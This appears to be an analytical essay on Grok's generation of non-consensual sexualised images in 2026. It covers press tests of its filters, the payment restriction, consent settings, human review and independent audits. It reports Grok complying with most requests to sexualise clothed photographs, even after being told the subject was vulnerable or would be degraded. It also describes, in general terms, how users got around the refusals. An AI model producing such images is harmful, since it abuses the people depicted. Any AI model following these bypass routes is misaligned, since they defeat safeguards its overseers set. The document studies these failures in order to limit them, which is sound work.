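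For a while, Grok's public output had stricter rules than its private output. This difference makes sense because a public picture reaches people who never asked for it. But anyone whom @grok refused could try another route. Kotaku, citing The Verge, reported that users without a subscription could still edit pictures through X's "Edit image" button. The standalone app also stayed free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

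The Guardian reported on 16 January that it had used Grok to turn photographs of fully clothed women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis. It could also post the videos on X, where anyone with an account could watch them within seconds. X's announcement concerned what the @grok account would edit, so it did not necessarily stop people from uploading videos they had made with Grok elsewhere.

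The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* describes the most systematic test, which Reuters ran. Nine reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the person was vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the pictures would be used to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts (67%). Reuters could not tell whether the model had changed. With samples this small, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

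ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical prompts, so a much stricter filter was clearly feasible. But other companies' filters have gaps too. Indicator's *Grok’s mass undressing event isn’t an aberration. It’s the new normal* notes that Wired found people using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to make non-consensual sexualised images.

Individual tests gave mixed results. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reported that Grok refused a prompt from Euronews on 20 January and responded that it could not reliably generate such images. A chatbot's description of its own safeguards is weak evidence, though. The Verge later found that Grok would undress a male reporter in his own photographs for free in the app, on the website and in X's chatbot. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent,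 still undresses men* reported that the website did not require an account.

On 9 March Offlimits made the video it later used in the Amsterdam case. It told the companies that free and paid accounts could still easily generate illegal material. The companies repeated Offlimits' prompts in the chatbot inside X, which refused them. Both results could be accurate, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt and the outlets may have had different filters. The judge did not think the refusals removed the doubt.

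In June, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on grok.com, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to evading the restrictions were also circulating openly. Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results shortly before the state sued in November, Popular AI reported. Most of these tests show only that abuse was still possible. Reuters measured a success rate, but for prompts its reporters had invented, so nobody knows how often ordinary users succeeded.

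### Why the January data can't isolate visibility

The flood on the public account did subside after the payment rule took effect. AI Forensics found that verified users, who mostly pay for that status, accounted for 22% of generations before the rule and virtually all of them afterward. If those users had carried on as before while everyone else stopped, the volume would have fallen by 78%. Genevieve Oh's hourly count of sexualised images fell by about 80% when the rule took effect. The two sources counted different things, so the match could be a coincidence, but it is what we would expect if the rule removed most requesters and barely changed what subscribers did.

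That doesn't explain why a much smaller share of the pictures showed people in minimal attire by 13 and 14 January. Excluding people who hadn't paid would lower that share only if subscribers had been requesting different kinds of pictures from everyone else. X may have turned on its new filter before announcing it, or the fashion for bikini pictures may have been fading. Indicator had predicted that the requests would probably die down as the trend faded and removals caught up.

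Publicity changed at the same time. Within two weeks of the surge, regulators had opened investigations, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Musk had warned requesters of consequences. Fear of punishment may have stopped some people, while news coverage may have given others the idea. No comparable group of users was exempt from the changes, so nobody can separate the effects of filters, access and publicity.

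X could have learned more by introducing each change at different times in different countries. It still would have learned nothing about the effect of visibility, because @grok's replies stayed public throughout.

### Payment and identity

X presented the payment rule as an extra layer of protection for women and children, according to Rediff's *X blocks Grok from creating explicit images after complaints* (2026). In Amsterdam the companies argued that it ended anonymous generation through @grok. A payment record can help a company or the police find a requester. xAI has pursued one requester, suing a Grok user in July over sexualised images of adults and children, according to Moon's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (2026). But the target can't see the payment record, so she may still know a paying requester only as an account with a made-up name.

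Many abusers were already paying users. Wired reported that the user who had Grok remove three Muslim women's headscarves, in a picture with over 700,000 views, had a verified account. Ashley St. Clair told Fortune (2026) that many of the accounts targeting her were also verified, and called the rule "not effective at all". According to Fontana and colleagues, Lefkowitz (2026) audited 43 incidents and concluded that X had monetised the feature without addressing the underlying risk. That seems a little harsh given how far the volume fell, but X does now earn money from the people whose requests it has to police.

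Identifying users is more useful if the company also bans offenders. The 1,526 confirmed cases in the spring study came from 839 users. If X had suspended every user immediately after their first case, it would have prevented the other 687 cases, or 45% of the total. This assumes that X detected each case instantly and that nobody returned with a new account. Requiring payment or an identity check would make returning harder.

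Access restrictions burden people who have done nothing wrong. A payment rule excludes users who can't afford a subscription, and an official ID requirement would deter people with good reasons to use a pseudonym, such as dissidents or people hiding from a violent partner. Daily limits are milder, but X had them when image editing was free, and they did not prevent the surge.

### Giving the person shown a say

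In January, 35 attorneys general asked xAI to let all X users control whether Grok can edit their content, according to the D.C. Attorney General's office (*Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit Images Generated By Grok*). If a woman turned editing off, Grok would refuse to edit any picture from her account. This would block the edit before an image was generated, and the software wouldn't have to judge whether the request was sexual. Since people tend to leave default settings alone, X would protect far more users by turning editing off for everyone and letting each user turn it on.

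A requester could get around the setting by saving the picture and uploading it. The setting also wouldn't cover photographs that friends or employers had posted, or people with no account. To protect them, the company could compare faces in uploaded pictures with a register of people who had refused. But it would then hold biometric data about people who may want nothing to do with the company.

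Asking the requester to confirm consent is easier but much weaker. The requester claimed to be the person in the picture in only 57 of the 1,526 confirmed spring cases, and more would presumably do so if it got them what they wanted. A false declaration would at least leave evidence. The Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026) reports that an earlier standalone version of Grok's image generator made it harder to use real photographs, so some obstacle is feasible.

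Requiring consent for every edit would let politicians veto caricatures of themselves. A rule covering only sexualised edits would still allow most satire, but the company would again need a filter to recognise those edits.

A platform could also give targets more control over what appears under their posts. Blocking @grok could stop it from replying there or using the target's photographs, as the performer Mikomi seems to have expected when she blocked it in January. A target could also have a button to delete any picture of herself, as Meta already offers for its AI videos. Deleting a picture would limit how long it stayed up and how many people joined in, but she would have to find it first, and other people could already have saved it.

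The power to delete an output immediately is riskier for text. If someone posted a fake war video and Grok correctly called it fake, that person could delete the correction. Immediate deletion therefore suits pictures of oneself, but a disputed statement needs a quick review first, perhaps with the target's objection displayed in the meantime.

Fontana and colleagues recommend a dedicated reporting route, rapid removal and a way to detect repeated targeting of the same person. Detecting repetition would help most in threads where strangers take turns editing the same photograph, because a single report could stop further edits.

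### Delay, review and limits on reach

Villanueva argues that requests to verify highly viral claims about conflicts should go to a human operator, and that delayed answers and warnings would also reduce errors. He acknowledges that the platform would have to recognise such requests in real time. Nobody has tested this on @grok, but in the Kirk case, a rule against naming suspects before the authorities did would have stopped the ten wrong accusations that CBS News found.

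Human review is probably impossible for all of Grok's text replies, but it may be feasible for images. In August 2025, Grok posted roughly 630,000 replies a day, based on counts from Mei and colleagues. If 2.5% of those replies included images, as in the spring data, 17 people working eight-hour shifts could have checked all of the roughly 16,000 images a day at 30 seconds each. During the January surge, at nearly 490,000 images a day, the same job would have taken about 510 people. With fewer reviewers, a queue would have formed and slowed the surge.

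Reviewers would have to look at disturbing material, and they would make mistakes. A delay would also remove much of the appeal of Grok, which typically answers in about a minute. For text, the company could hold back only answers that accuse a named private person of something serious, though its software would have to recognise such answers.

X could instead let @grok post immediately but limit how far the post spreads. Its ranking system already pulls in posts from accounts that a user doesn't follow, and filters out blocked accounts and content it detects as violent or spam, Desmarais reported. X could also stop recommending Grok's pictures of real people and turn off reposts. This would make little difference to most replies, which get about 20 views, but it could matter a great deal for the rare picture that hundreds of thousands of people see. The target and her friends would still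 find the picture under her post. If X also limited text, correct fact-checks would reach even fewer people than they do now.

### What outsiders can measure

A company that made all its outputs private could hide a problem without solving it. Every count of January's surge came from public posts, which let journalists and researchers show the scale of the abuse within days. X began restricting image generation less than two weeks after the surge started. The Grok app had looser rules and produced far more explicit material, but no outsider has measured how often people abused it.

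In the illustrative example, suppose returning images privately doubled harmful requests from 5,000 to 10,000 and people shared 10% of the results. Outsiders would see the number of public images fall from 5,000 to 1,000 and could reasonably report an 80% improvement, even though the number created had doubled.

Still, public display has been a poor way to measure abuse. Fontana and colleagues acknowledge that the research accounts they resorted to probably broke X's rules. Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over data it had collected from X. A court dismissed the lawsuit, but an appeal was still pending in January 2026, Conger and colleagues reported. X can therefore obstruct researchers even when everything is public. Posts also disappear before anyone can count them. Relying on public display also harms the targets, because strangers could see every picture counted.

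### Whether being seen restrains users

Midjourney's founder, David Holz, has argued that users show more restraint when others can see their images. This is plausible because people who share a gallery can learn what others find acceptable, and someone may hesitate to make a cruel picture that will appear beside their username.

Grok's private output was much more explicit than its public output, which fits the argument that being seen deters people. But grok.com also had looser filters and a "Spicy Mode" for adult content, so the difference could come from what each outlet allowed. The January surge is evidence against a strong version of the claim, since users made millions of sexualised images in public, though they might have made even more in private.

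The Telegram user who complained that people posting under women's photographs would ruin Grok for everyone seems to have feared losing the tool, not his reputation. Even if requesters feel no shame, visibility can restrain abuse by prompting a company or regulator to intervene. But intervention takes time, and the pictures stay up in the meantime.

Midjourney's public gallery gives a user little reason to attack a particular woman, whereas a reply on X reaches her directly and may win approval from the user's friends. Midjourney also sells Stealth mode on its more expensive plans, so the people with the most to hide can pay to avoid whatever restraint the gallery provides.

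Midjourney could test Holz's claim by comparing how often its filters reject the same users' prompts before and after they turn on Stealth mode. An increase would support the claim, though some users may buy the mode because they already plan to make something they wouldn't want others to see. Offering the mode free to randomly chosen users would avoid that problem.

### Access, logs and audits as substitutes

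Independent auditors can measure abuse without every picture being shown to the public. If about 3% of image conversations were abusive, a random sample of 10,000 would be enough to estimate the rate to within about a third of a percentage point. The auditors could draw that sample from the company's logs, including private chats, and check both the pictures that the filters passed and the ones they blocked. They could publish separate figures for requests, refusals, images created and images shared.

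Such an audit would improve on outsiders' studies of public posts because it would cover deleted and private images. But it would intrude on users, whose private conversations can contain medical or family secrets. Auditors could reduce the intrusion by looking only at image requests, removing account names and working on the company's premises. They would still need to choose the sample themselves, because a company could pick one that made its filters look more effective than they are.

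European law gives researchers only limited access to data. The Digital Services Act provision that Fontana and colleagues used covers data that is already public. A separate procedure lets approved researchers request non-public data, but only from very large platforms and search engines. AI Forensics notes that the Act doesn't currently cover Grok's website and app, and recommends requiring all providers of general-purpose AI models to monitor and report this kind of abuse. Regulators sometimes have broader powers. In January, the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026.

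Outsiders can also test a private service with their own accounts, as Reuters did, without reading anyone's conversations. These tests show how a model responds, but not how often people make similar requests. The law also limits what testers can try. Reuters did not request full nudity or explicit sex acts, and the companies told the Amsterdam court that they had not tested prompts specifying a child's age because such testing is prohibited.

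Audits could probably replace public display as a way to measure how many abusive pictures users make, if companies had to give auditors access and the auditors sampled independently. Voluntary access looks much less promising, given that X refused to share even public data. Audits would not fully replace visibility, though. An auditor might report that users had made 5,000 abusive pictures, but a woman shown in one of them would not learn about it unless somebody told her.
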